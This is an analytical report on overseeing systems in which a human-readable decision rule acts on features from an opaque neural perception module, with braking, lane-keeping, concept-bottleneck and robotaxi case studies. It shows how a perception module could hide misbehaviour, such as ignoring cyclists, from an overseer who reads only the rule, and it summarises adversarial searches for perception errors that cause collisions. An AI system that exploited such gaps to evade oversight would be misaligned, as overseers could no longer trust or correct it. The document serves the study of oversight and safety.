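# Oversight of a readable policy that acts on features from an opaque perception module

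## Systems that split perception from decision

Many systems that act on camera images, x-rays or other raw sensor data have two parts. The first is a neural network that turns the raw data into a few named features, such as the distance to the car ahead, the car's offset from the middle of its lane, or whether a knee has a bone spur. The second part uses only those features and applies a human-readable rule to produce an action or a verdict. Engineers have built self-driving cars this way for more than two decades, and machine-learning researchers also use this design for image classifiers.

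The decision rule may fit on one line, while the perception network may have millions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them what the network will output for a new image. An inspector who wants to know what the whole system will do can therefore read only the rule, and it is unclear how much that helps when they cannot read the network.

### The two parts

The perception module g, which is learned and opaque, maps the raw input x to a feature estimate, ẑ = g(x). The readable policy π maps that estimate to an action, a = π(ẑ). The estimate can differ from z, the true value of the same features in the world. The dynamics F map the world's full state s and the action a to the next state, s' = F(s, a).

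A lane-keeping car shows the design at its plainest. In the version that Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, describe, a camera image goes to LaneNet, a network that picks out the pixels belonging to lane markings. Further code fits a curve through those pixels and redraws it as if from above. Out come two numbers: the offset d̂, which is the car's estimated distance from the middle of the lane, and the heading difference ψ̂, the estimated angle between the car's direction and the lane's. Everything up to this point counts as the perception module. The policy is the Stanley controller, a standard steering formula:

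a = ψ̂ + arctan(K · d̂ / v)

Here a is the steering angle, v the forward speed and K a constant that sets how hard the car corrects. A cap keeps the result within the largest angle the wheels can turn. A reader can check the formula's output with a calculator. For example, with K at 1 per second, a speed of 10 m/s, an offset of half a metre and no heading difference, the formula gives a correction of just under three degrees.

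Each steering angle moves the car, which changes the next image, so engineers call the system a closed loop. One step of the loop is s' = F(s, π(g(x))), where the image x depends on the state s and on things outside anyone's control, such as the light and the road surface. Hsieh and colleagues start from the observation that it is easy to specify what the whole car must do, which is stay between the lines, but nobody can fully specify the perception module g, because nobody can define a lane in terms of pixel brightness. Control theorists state a requirement like staying between the lines as an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside.

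The second kind of system has no loop. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that first predict human-named concepts and then predict the label from those concepts alone. The main example grades osteoarthritis of the knee. The perception module estimates ten clinical findings from an x-ray, including bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space. The upper part uses these estimates to assign a severity grade. In the notation above, a is the grade, and F drops out because the grade does not alter the next x-ray. The researchers had about 36,000 data points on which radiologists had recorded both the findings and the grade. They trained the two parts separately, in sequence or jointly, and this choice affects what the estimates contain.

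The model is called a "bottleneck" because the image can influence the grade only through those ten numbers. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than a hundred works on such models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) call the result "selective interpretability". A person can follow the reasoning from the concepts to the output, but the way the model extracts those concepts from the image may be as complex as before.

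The upper part varies in how readable it is. In the knee model of Koh and colleagues, it was a small three-layer neural network, which is hardly a readable policy. To tell 200 bird species apart by 112 attributes such as wing colour, they used a single linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the attributes for each species. A person can read that layer in principle, though it has 22,400 weights. According to Knab and colleagues, designers typically keep the upper part interpretable, often by using a linear or sparse model.

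### Why designers split the system

Systems split perception from decision partly for ordinary engineering reasons. Control engineers have long designed the estimator, which works out the state of the machine, separately from the controller, which acts on that estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) gives a theoretical and a practical reason for doing so. In theory, under suitable assumptions, designing the two separately loses no optimality. In practice, specifications for each part allow unit tests and modular design, so a team can test the steering code on made-up offsets without a camera. But learned perception modules come without error specifications, so a team using LaneNet, for example, has no stated limit on how far off it may be in fog. Later work tries to fill this gap with perception contracts, which bound what the module may report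 in each state.

A second attraction of these systems is that people can read their rules, and the best demonstration comes from a video game. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play Atari games from named features such as positions, speeds and the distances between objects, then converted each trained agent into a decision tree. The tree for Pong showed that the agent placed its paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent follows the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent's score dropped to the level of random play. The scores of conventional deep networks did too, even though heat maps of the pixels that mattered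 to those networks had highlighted the ball along with both paddles. Removing the opponent from the feature list fixed the problem in the tree-based agent.

This is good evidence that reading a policy can expose a fault that testing in the usual environment misses, but it is not evidence about perception, because the features in these runs were read from the game's memory with almost no error. Delfosse and colleagues tested noisy features (5% missed detections and a few pixels of jitter) on neural versions of the agents, not on the readable trees.

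A person can intervene on a concept bottleneck model by replacing a predicted concept with their own value and recomputing the output. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can change that value and see how the grade changes. When Koh and colleagues simulated this on the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten findings cut the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. They took the corrections from the dataset's labels, so they measured the improvement possible with the right answers rather than what a busy radiologist would achieve.

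In the same experiments, correcting the findings made the grades slightly worse in a model whose training put very little weight on getting the findings right, because its concept values no longer lined up well with the findings they were named after. Corrections were also less effective when a more readable linear formula replaced the three-layer network, for reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain.

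*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns each camera image from a household robot into scores for concepts such as "bread inside microwave", and a decision tree uses the scores to select the robot's next skill. In one episode, the bread was already in the microwave and the robot should have closed the door, but the tree selected the skill for opening it. Tracing the path through the tree showed that "bread inside microwave" had scored 0.555, below the threshold of 0.578. When the researchers set the score to 1.0 by hand, the tree selected the right skill. The tree's logic was therefore sound, and the error came from the perception module, which had scored one concept too low. This is a single example selected by the researchers, and somebody had to look at the scene to know which score was wrong.

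Splitting perception from decision can reduce accuracy, depending on the task. On the knee task, the best bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441. On birds, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

Commercial driving systems are moving away from a strict split between perception and decision. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) write that modular pipelines are easier to debug and let engineers replace one part at a time, but they describe an industry moving to single networks that run from sensors to controls. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with one such network. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines the two approaches. Its *Demonstrably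 Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange learned embeddings, which are long vectors of unnamed numbers, while the model also outputs explicit objects, attributes and road elements for safety checks. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects both a separate module for every task, which became unmaintainable, and a single network from pixels to steering, which is a black box. Waymo instead uses an independent layer to check every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, though it describes that layer as AI-based too.

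Readable rules have thus partly shifted from driving the car to guarding the system that drives it. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes such rules, most of which use a distance measured in the scene to calculate the highest speed from which the car can still stop. Such a guard depends on its distance estimates just as a driving policy would.

### A braking rule

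A simpler example is a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, with brakes that can slow it at 8 m/s². Under constant braking, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the car needs 400 / 16 = 25 m to stop. This deceleration is realistic for an emergency. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) uses emergency stops at 0.7 to 0.85 *g*, or about 6.9 to 8.3 m/s².

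The car's camera takes a frame every 2 m of travel, or ten frames a second at the initial speed. The perception module turns each frame into one number, the estimated gap to the obstacle in metres. The whole policy reads:

*Brake fully, and keep braking, once the estimated gap is 30 m or less.*

The 30 m threshold is the stopping distance plus a 5 m margin. Practical systems use thresholds of the same form. For example, the rule-based controller in *Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2021) adds a fixed safety margin to the minimum braking distance at the current speed. In the common notation, x is the frame, z is the true gap, ẑ is the estimated gap, and a is either full braking or none. To "keep braking", the rule needs one bit of memory, which a = π(ẑ) leaves out. We can treat that bit as an extra feature that the car's own software supplies without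 error.

### Oversight and hidden misalignment

Oversight of such a system means that a person reads the policy, judges whether it prescribes the right action in each situation it names, and can reject it, rewrite it or overrule a feature estimate. The overseer can also run the perception module on test images and record the results, but cannot tell from reading the module how it will respond to images nobody has tried.

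Reading the policy π shows exactly how actions depend on the estimated features ẑ, but the overseer wants to know how they depend on the true state s. Suppose a car's policy is to brake when the estimated distance to an obstacle is 30 m or less. If the true distance is 28 m but the perception module reports 34 m, the car follows its policy and does not brake. A casual reader would expect it to brake because they would take the rule to refer to the true distance.

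Hidden misalignment is behaviour that departs from what the policy's text appears to specify, because of the perception module's output. In symbols, π(ẑ) differs from π(z), and for a graded output such as a steering angle, it differs by enough to matter. The definition does not require intent. Delfosse and colleagues use the same phrase more loosely, for faults that inspecting a transparent agent would reveal. The fault in their Pong agent was in the tree, where a reader could find it, but the braking car's fault does not appear in the policy's text.

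An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involved a system that split perception from decision. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose its next move based on factors such as who was involved in the collision, where the impact fell and how severe it seemed. In many cases the taxi would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Few inspectors would object to that rule, but the software misclassified the impact as lateral and ordered the taxi to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, as Fortune (2024) reported, and injured her severely.

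Cruise calculated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and it recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless units. The updated subsystem both detected collisions and selected the response, so the filing does not show whether Cruise fixed the fault by improving perception or by making the rule more cautious.

Perception can undermine a readable policy in three ways. A feature can be inaccurate, as when an obstacle is 28 m away and the estimate is 34 m. It can encode information beyond what it is named for, as when the exact decimals of a bone-spur score also encode how narrow the joint space is. It can also measure something else entirely, as when the number labelled "gap" tracks how wide the obstacle looks in the image, which agrees with distance until a narrower obstacle appears.

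## What reading the policy alone can establish

An overseer can fully understand the braking rule in a minute, but can't tell from the rule alone how the car will behave. Under the same rule, the car could brake in time for every obstacle or never brake, depending on the perception module that supplies the rule's inputs.

### One policy, many behaviours

Let b be any behaviour, meaning a function that assigns an action b(x) to every input x. Suppose that b uses only actions the policy π can produce. Mathematicians call the set of those actions the range of π. Then some perception module g makes the whole system behave exactly like b:

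π(g(x)) = b(x) for every input x

The proof constructs the module. For each action a in the range, let r(a) be one feature value that triggers it, so that π(r(a)) = a. Such a value exists because every action in the range is triggered by some feature value. Let g(x) = r(b(x)). The policy receives r(b(x)) and returns b(x), as required. The module computes the action b(x) and outputs a feature value that makes the policy take it.

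If the perception module reports only two distances, 20 m to start braking and 100 m to leave the brakes off, it determines when the car brakes, and the 30 m threshold in the rule no longer matters. The module can also control the lane-keeping formula, a = ψ̂ + arctan(K · d̂ / v), just as easily. If it always reports an offset d̂ of zero, the second term vanishes and the steering angle equals the reported heading difference ψ̂, so the module can set any steering angle within the cap by reporting that angle as ψ̂.

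In a less extreme example, two cars run the same policy with different perception modules, so an overseer cannot tell them apart by reading the policy. The first module always outputs the true gap. The car takes a frame every 2 m, so the first estimate of 30 m or less arrives when the gap is between 28 and 30 m, and the car stops 3 to 5 m short of the obstacle. The second module does the same unless the obstacle is a cyclist, in which case it outputs 100 m. With this module, the car does not brake for a cyclist waiting at a junction and hits them at 72 km/h.

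Testing might not distinguish the two modules either. If one obstacle in a hundred is a cyclist, a random sample of 50 obstacles has a 60% chance of containing no cyclists (0.99^50), and both modules look perfect on such a sample.

The argument shows that bad modules exist, but not that training produces them. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained to match measured distances to misjudge cyclists, unless cyclists are rare in its training data. Training the module on the final action as well as on the features makes its outputs more likely to depart from the named quantities, which is one source of leakage. The module can also respond only to information in its input, so it cannot respond to a cyclist outside the camera's view. But the policy is equally consistent with both cars, so an overseer who thinks the cyclist fault unlikely must base that confidence on the training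 data, on tests or on some limit on g.

### What the text does settle

Reading the policy is enough to rule out every action outside its range. Whatever the camera shows, the braking rule cannot accelerate the car, steer it or apply the brakes halfway, and the lane-keeping controller cannot exceed its cap on the steering angle.

A reader can also work out that, with accurate features, the braking rule leaves a margin of at least 3 m, provided the brakes deliver 8 m/s² and the obstacle doesn't move. Those conditions concern the dynamics F, so the policy text alone doesn't establish the margin. If the designer had written 20 m instead of 30 m, the same calculation would show that a car needing 25 m to stop would hit the obstacle even with perfect perception. An overseer could then reject the policy without knowing anything about g.

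Some further conclusions hold for every sequence of estimates. Once the car starts braking, no later estimate can release the brakes, because the rule requires it to keep braking. The car still stops if the estimates jump between 28 m and 34 m. A reader can also see the drawback of this requirement, which is that one false estimate of 20 m on an empty motorway brings the car to a halt.

Designers can enlarge this last group of conclusions by giving the features less influence. If they limit the car to 10 m/s (36 km/h), enforced from the speedometer, no camera error can make it hit a stationary obstacle faster than that, but the car is slow on every road. At the extreme, a policy that always keeps the brakes on is safe with any perception module, but the car never moves. For policies that do rely on the features, engineers have to calculate how much perception error a given controller can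 tolerate.

### Faults in the policy itself

Reading the policy is most useful when the fault lies in the policy, as it did with the Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues did not know that the opponent follows the ball until reading the decision tree led them to check. They suggest that the agent relied on the paddle because the ball flickers, which makes the paddle the steadier signal.

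Removing the opponent from the feature list fixed the problem without lowering the agent's score in ordinary play. The corrected agent averaged 17.5 points, against 17.2 for the agent that could use the opponent's position. It also kept playing when the opponent was invisible, and won points by returning steep shots that the opponent struggled to catch.

The same researchers found a second fault in agents trained on Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey. The agents learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earned more points. An extra reward for moving towards the joey led the agent to complete the level. The readable tree was less useful here, because anyone watching the game could see that the kangaroo was not climbing.

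The Pong discovery depended on trustworthy object features. The tree showed that the agent used a number labelled as the opponent's height, and the researchers could trust the label because the number came from the game's memory. If a learned detector had reported the ball's height as the opponent's, the tree would have looked the same and the diagnosis would have been wrong. The mistake would have been hard to detect from the numbers themselves, since the two heights are almost perfectly correlated.

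The test with the invisible opponent would have exposed the confusion, because an agent tracking the ball would have passed it. The hypothesis came from reading the tree, and this test confirmed it. The repair also relied on good features. Deleting the opponent's position works only if no other feature encodes it, which is easy to ensure with values read from memory and much harder with the outputs of a learned network. Delfosse and colleagues note that learned object detectors can replace the memory readings when the agent plays, but that performance drops.

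### Faults beneath the policy

A traffic-sign classifier gives the clearest count of the errors that inspecting the upper part would miss. In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) used a concept bottleneck model to build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their system recognises roadwork signs on motorways so that the car can hand control back to the driver, which makes a missed sign the dangerous error.

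A roadwork sign is as hard to define in pixels as a lane, but people can describe it as a white triangle with a red border and a construction symbol. The researchers described all 43 types of sign in a German dataset this way, using 43 concepts for colours, shapes, numbers and symbols. A requirement such as "detect roadwork signs" can then be split into smaller, testable ones, for example that the network recognises the red border in at least a given share of roadwork images.

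This gives the overseer a much more detailed specification but lowers accuracy somewhat. Over 50 training runs, the concept model classified 97.3% of signs correctly on average, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network. Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute part of the drop to passing on each concept as a plain yes or no, which they did to prevent leakage.

The concepts and the final label were both right on 12,288 of 12,630 test images. The label was wrong on 285 images, and each of those also had at least one wrong concept, so the upper part never mislabelled a sign whose concepts were all correct. An overseer could have checked the upper part's answer for each of the 43 correct descriptions and found no fault, but that check would have revealed nothing about the 285 errors.

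In the remaining 57 cases, the model reached the right label from at least one wrong concept. For instance, it recognised the end of an 80 km/h limit while wrongly detecting a red border on the sign. The researchers call such cases particularly worrying because the label is correct but the stated reasons for it are partly false.

The safety case also includes rules that check the concepts while the system runs. For example, each sign must have exactly one main colour, exactly one shape and at most one border colour. These rules catch incoherent reports. When the network found no colour or shape on a priority-road sign, its report violated two of them.

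The rules cannot catch a wrong report that describes a real sign. The best concept model missed one roadwork sign because it failed to detect the construction symbol, and the remaining concepts, a white triangle with a red border, correctly describe a yield sign. In another image, the network mistook an ice warning for a blue, round keep-right sign and got seven concepts wrong, but that report also satisfies every rule. Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that the concept predictor is still a black box, and that concepts would be harder to define for pedestrians than for traffic signs.

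Road tests of a self-driving car show how an observer can still find a fault beneath the readable part. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) worked with a planner from Motional, which develops robotaxis. The planner is a neural network trained on 80 hours of human driving. It generates several possible paths, scores them and picks the highest-scoring one.

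The researchers replaced the last layer of the car's planner with a classifier for concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", followed by a new layer that scores each path from those concepts alone. They call the result CW-Net (concept-wrapper network). In this report's notation, ẑ is the set of concept values, π is the new scoring layer, and g is the opaque part, which covers the car's object detection and most of its planner.

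In simulation, CW-Net drove almost exactly like the original planner, with less than 1% difference on every measure. Its concept classifier found 77% of the cases in which a concept applied, but only 23% of the concepts it reported were correct. The scoring layer could evidently reproduce the planner's choices from values that often did not match their names. This is expected from the range argument, because the layer needs values that rank the paths correctly, whatever those values are called.

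The display of concept values was still informative in closed-course tests with an experienced safety driver. In one test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But just before each stop, the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose sharply, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place, with nearly the same pattern of speed and concept values. The display had indicated the right cause, but it could not show why the network responded to an empty road as if a vehicle were stopped there.

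In another test, the car stopped reliably for a cyclist while "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on the self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the car's object detection had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists. The planner chose paths that would have led the car into the cyclist, and a separate rule-based safety system stopped the car each time. Tomov (2026) describes the planner in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* as an early experimental version with notable gaps.

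This is close to the cyclist fault in the braking example, which reading the scoring layer would not have revealed. The driver found that fault by comparing a low reported value with a cyclist in plain view. Even then, the value could have meant that the planner ignored cyclists or that the classifier was bad at naming them, and only the later analysis showed which.

### Whether people notice the errors

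The range argument is about what a perfect reader could conclude. Real overseers also have to notice when something is wrong, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether transparency helps them do so.

Kenny and colleagues recreated three situations from the road tests in an online study with 120 people. In the third, a car stopped near a pick-up zone because of parked vehicles, but the driver suspected the zone itself was the cause. One group saw CW-Net's concept explanation of each stop, and a control group saw a generic explanation. All participants then rated their agreement with the driver's first, mistaken guess. Agreement averaged 3.37 in the first group and 5.46 in the control group, a very large difference for a study of this kind.

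The test was favourable, though, because the researchers had picked situations in which the explanation had already corrected the driver. The study therefore shows that people accept good explanations, but not whether they would reject bad ones, which is important when most reported concepts are wrong.

A revised version of the work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026 with broader experiments. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one study involved nine Motional experts and 30 other people. Another, with 99 participants, used recordings from public roads to compare concept explanations with information about speed and steering. Concept explanations improved people's predictions of what the car would do, including during surprising events. Drivers needed time to interpret the percentages on the display. Nobody has shown that the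 explanations reduce crashes.

MIT's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* says that training on 130 million scenes lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 23% precision in the 2024 version, and The Rundown reports that the published validation results still contain classification errors.

An older and much larger set of experiments points the other way. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) describes randomised trials in which 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions and differed only in how many features they used and whether people could see their workings. People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following the model when it was right, and transparency made them worse at spotting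 and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The difference may lie in what people had to do with the information. In the road tests, drivers could compare a single percentage with a scene they could see, so a mismatch was easy to spot. A person studying how a whole model works has to find the mistake among mostly correct details. Neither line of research tested a readable rule that takes input from a faulty camera, but the 2018 result is a reason to doubt that understanding the braking rule makes an overseer more likely to question a reported gap of 34 m. To catch that error, the overseer needs an independent measurement of the gap.

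## How perception errors reach actions

If nobody corrects the reported gap of 34 m, the car does not brake when the true gap is 28 m. At the next frame, a tenth of a second later, it is 26 m from the obstacle and still travelling at 20 m/s. With the right estimate it would have been 26.04 m away at 19.2 m/s, so the error leaves it 4 cm closer and 0.8 m/s faster.

The car needs 25 m to stop, so when it is 28 m from the obstacle it has a 3 m margin. If it brakes, the margin stays at 3 m because the gap and the stopping distance shrink together. Each frame without braking reduces the margin by 2 m. One frame with a bad estimate leaves 1 m, and after a second the car will hit the obstacle however accurate the later estimates are.

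The damage from a perception error can grow or fade around the closed loop, depending on the policy and the dynamics as well as the perception module.

### Small errors in a smooth loop

With a steering formula like the lane-keeping car's, a slightly wrong estimate gives a slightly wrong action, and simple algebra limits the damage. Imagine two cars that start in the same state. One receives the true features z, and the other receives estimates that are never wrong by more than ε. Two numbers describe the loop:

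- K is the most that the next state can change per unit of error in the estimate. (It is not the constant K in the steering formula.)
- L is the growth factor of the error-free loop, meaning the most by which one step can multiply the difference between two states when the features are exact.

Let D be the deviation between the two cars after t steps, and D' the deviation one step later. The step multiplies the old deviation by at most L, and the new perception error adds at most Kε:

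D' ≤ L · D + Kε

The deviation starts at zero, so after T steps it is at most Kε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)). This geometric series sums to

Kε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

or to TKε if L is exactly 1. For 20 steps, the limit is about 57Kε at L = 1.1, 20Kε at L = 1 and 8.8Kε at L = 0.9. The gap widens with time. When L is 0.9 the deviation never exceeds 10Kε, however long the car drives, but at L = 1.1 the limit passes 1,100Kε after 50 steps.

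For example, a much simplified lane-keeper might remove a tenth of the estimated offset at each step, so that d' = d − 0.1 · d̂, with L = 0.9 and K = 0.1. If the perception module always reports the car as 20 cm further left than it is, the car drifts right. By the formula, the deviation can be at most 17.6 cm after 20 steps and 20 cm in the long run. The car does settle 20 cm off centre, because the module reports an offset of zero there.

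An overseer can work out K and L from the policy and the dynamics without inspecting the perception module, but ε has to come from elsewhere, usually from tests that support a statistical error bound. That bound must also hold in the states the car reaches after perception errors. Images from a car that has drifted towards the kerb may be rare in the training data, and the module may be less accurate on them. If the module finds no lane at all, the error is not small, so the calculation does not apply.

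### Thresholds and missed frames

Most perception errors don't change the braking rule's action, but a few change it completely. Estimates of 30 m and 30.001 m differ by only a millimetre, yet one triggers full braking and the other triggers none, a difference of 0.8 m/s at the next frame. This jump stays the same size however small the error that causes it, so no finite K exists for which Kε bounds the jump.

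Suppose frames arrive when the true gap between the car and the obstacle is 30, 28, 26 and 24 m. If the car starts braking at a gap of b metres, the square of its speed when it reaches the obstacle is 400 − 16b. If that number is negative, the car stops before reaching the obstacle.

| Perception module's output | Braking starts at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gap | 30 m | Stops 5 m short |
| 4 m too far | 26 m | Stops 1 m short |
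| 5 m too far | 24 m | Hits at 4 m/s (14 km/h) |
| Obstacle missed at 30 and 28 m | 26 m | Stops 1 m short |
| Obstacle missed at 30, 28 and 26 m | 24 m | Hits at 4 m/s |
| Obstacle missed in every frame | Never | Hits at 20 m/s (72 km/h) |

An overestimate of 4.1 m is as bad as one of 5 m, because at 26 m either one raises the estimate above the threshold. A contract for the braking rule also has to allow for the timing of the frames. If they arrived at 28.5, 26.5 and 24.5 m, a constant overestimate of 4 m would delay braking to 24.5 m and cause an impact at 2.8 m/s.

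The chance of three misses in a row depends heavily on whether the misses are related. Suppose the module misses the obstacle in 10% of frames. If each miss is independent, the chance of missing all three critical frames is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If the module misses one obstacle in ten in every frame and never misses the others, the chance is 10%, and the car hits the missed obstacle at full speed. If half of all misses carry over to the next frame, the chance is 2.5%, and if 90% carry over, it is 8.1%. Someone who knows only the 10% miss rate cannot tell which case applies. Independence is the least plausible case, because the obstacle, the light and the viewing angle hardly change in a tenth of a second.

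Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured this effect in simulation. They replaced the perception module of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, with a perception error model, which takes the true objects from the simulator and returns what a flawed perception module might output.

In one set of tests, the car followed another vehicle to a red light while the error model randomly dropped and restored detection of that vehicle. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but higher shares brought no further improvement. The length of the longest run of missed frames mattered much more. Even with few detections, the car could avoid a collision if each run of misses was short.

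Short lapses are dangerous when the policy needs an object's history. In another test, a pedestrian crossed the road and the error model detected them in every frame, but sometimes treated them as a new object. The software cannot calculate the speed of an object it has just started tracking. As the chance of losing track approached one half, the software no longer predicted the crossing and the car did not brake.

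The same experiments exposed a fault in the policy. When a pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, the software failed even when it was given exact positions, so better perception would not have helped.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used control theory to analyse noise and missed detections together in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*. They modelled a cruise controller that keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with random noise in every measurement and a distance reading that drops out and returns at random. They derived a condition under which the average squared deviation from the target stays bounded. The bound is higher when the controller passes on more noise and lower when it corrects deviations faster. These two factors play roles similar to those of Kε and L above, but the bound applies to an average,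 so it does not rule out an occasional large deviation.

They also designed a controller that is easy to read. When distance is available, it brakes by 2.61 m/s² for each metre that the car is too close and 1.76 m/s² for each metre per second that it is too fast. When distance is missing, it uses only the speed difference, multiplied by 2.52. They ran 500 simulations per method to compare it with a rule-based controller, a learned controller and the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets acceleration from speed and the gap ahead.

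In the easier tests, the distance reading dropped out after two seconds on average and returned a quarter of a second later, so it was missing about 11% of the time. All four controllers were stable behind a car at constant speed. Behind a car with varying speed, the rule-based controller and the Intelligent Driver Model became much less accurate. Yan and colleagues then made dropouts more frequent, so that the distance was missing about 43% of the time. Only their own controller remained stable, and others had collisions after about 4 and 7 seconds.

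A short, readable policy can therefore tolerate a lot of missing data if its designers plan for it. But this controller switches formula when the reading drops out, so it needs a signal that the reading is missing. The braking car gets no such signal when its module reports an empty road. Yan and colleagues also assume the dropout rates are known in advance, and acknowledge that in practice the rates may change with weather, traffic and light.

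### Why accuracy scores mislead

Suppose one perception module overestimates every gap above 40 m by 20 m and is exact at 40 m and below. A second module overestimates the gap by 5 m at 30, 28 and 26 m and is exact everywhere else. Over an approach from 100 m to 24 m, the average error is 15.4 m for the first module and only 0.4 m for the second. Yet the car with the first module stops 5 m short of the obstacle, while the car with the second hits it.

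Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, turned this distinction into a general measure. They consider planners that choose the action with the highest expected utility, a score that rewards progress and penalises things like collisions and harsh braking. A perception error affects the choice only if it changes the difference in expected utility between the best action and some alternative. They call the part of an error that changes this difference "planning-critical" and the rest "planning-invariant".

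In their example, a car 2 m wide drives along a road 6 m wide. A traffic cone stands 2 to 3 m to the left of the car's centre line, but the perception module places it 0 to 1 m to the left. Driving on carries a penalty of 10 points if the cone is within 1 m of the centre line and no penalty otherwise, while an emergency stop always carries a penalty of 5. Driving on is therefore better by 5 points given the cone's true position, but the reported position makes stopping look better by 5. Only a third of the squared error is planning-critical, since the rest concerns exactly where the cone stands inside or outside the car's path, which does not affect the choice.

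Their measure can rate missing a distant object as worse than missing a nearer one. For a car travelling at 14 m/s with gentle brakes that need about 30 m to stop it, failing to detect a parked vehicle at 30 m is worse than failing to detect it at 20 m. Detection at 30 m would just have prevented the collision, but at 20 m the car would hit the vehicle anyway. A common score that gives more weight to nearby objects ranks these two errors the other way round.

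When Li and Yang trained a real detector, its standard detection score tended to rise throughout 15 rounds, but the two planning-based scores barely improved after the seventh. They then asked ten drivers to judge which of two perception errors was worse, using 258 pairs of scenarios on which the scores disagreed. The drivers agreed with the new measure over the standard score in 82% of cases, and over an earlier planning-based score in 61%. These are opinions about severity, so they do not show that the measure predicts crashes.

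A planning-based score can also mislead if the planner is flawed. The Motional planner in Kenny and colleagues' road tests had no suitable input for cyclists, so a score built on it could treat a missed cyclist as harmless. Li and Yang accept that engineers must verify the planner first. A readable policy is easier to verify, and it lets an overseer see which perception errors would matter. For the braking rule, these are errors that put the estimate on the wrong side of 30 m.

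### Searching for the worst errors

A collision can happen despite a high detection score in realistic software too. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for sequences of perception errors that kept the detection score as high as possible while still making a planner break a driving rule. They tested two planners in five scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator. One planner optimises the car's path, and the other follows a lane using the Intelligent Driver Model.

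The search first hides one vehicle at a time to find which disappearances cause a collision. It then finds the shortest disappearance that still causes one. Finally, it restores detections at random and adds small errors in position and direction, keeping each change that raises the score without preventing the collision.

In a left turn across traffic, the search found a sequence of perception errors that caused a collision with one missed detection and 389 correct ones. The average position error was 6 cm, and the standard detection score was 0.98 out of 1. Most of the error sequences scored above the 99th percentile of a leading detector's results on real data. Sadeghi and colleagues had already tuned the system so that 100 random samples of typical errors in each scenario caused no collisions. Such sampling can therefore miss rare combinations of errors that do cause them.

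The Intelligent Driver Model was harder to fool when it followed another car at constant speed. The best-scoring sequence in that task needed 148 missed detections and 327 correct ones, and scored 0.81. The researchers suggest that the task was easier because the car only had to adjust its speed, so the result does not show that simple formulas are more robust in general.

Nobody knows how often such errors would occur on the road. The sequences were fairly likely under an error model fitted to the real detector, but small random changes to them quickly removed most of the failures, so each dangerous sequence seems to occupy a small region among many harmless ones. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that nobody can add up the probability of all such regions. The search can therefore show that a weakness exists, but not that it is rare enough to accept.

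One objection to this work is that its error model was too simple. The model altered each object separately and added no false ones, whereas real detectors may report the same car twice or misjudge a whole row of parked cars. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to reproduce such patterns. Given the true objects and a map of the scene, the network generates output like that of a particular detector. They fitted it to three camera-based detectors using nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 real 20-second driving scenes.

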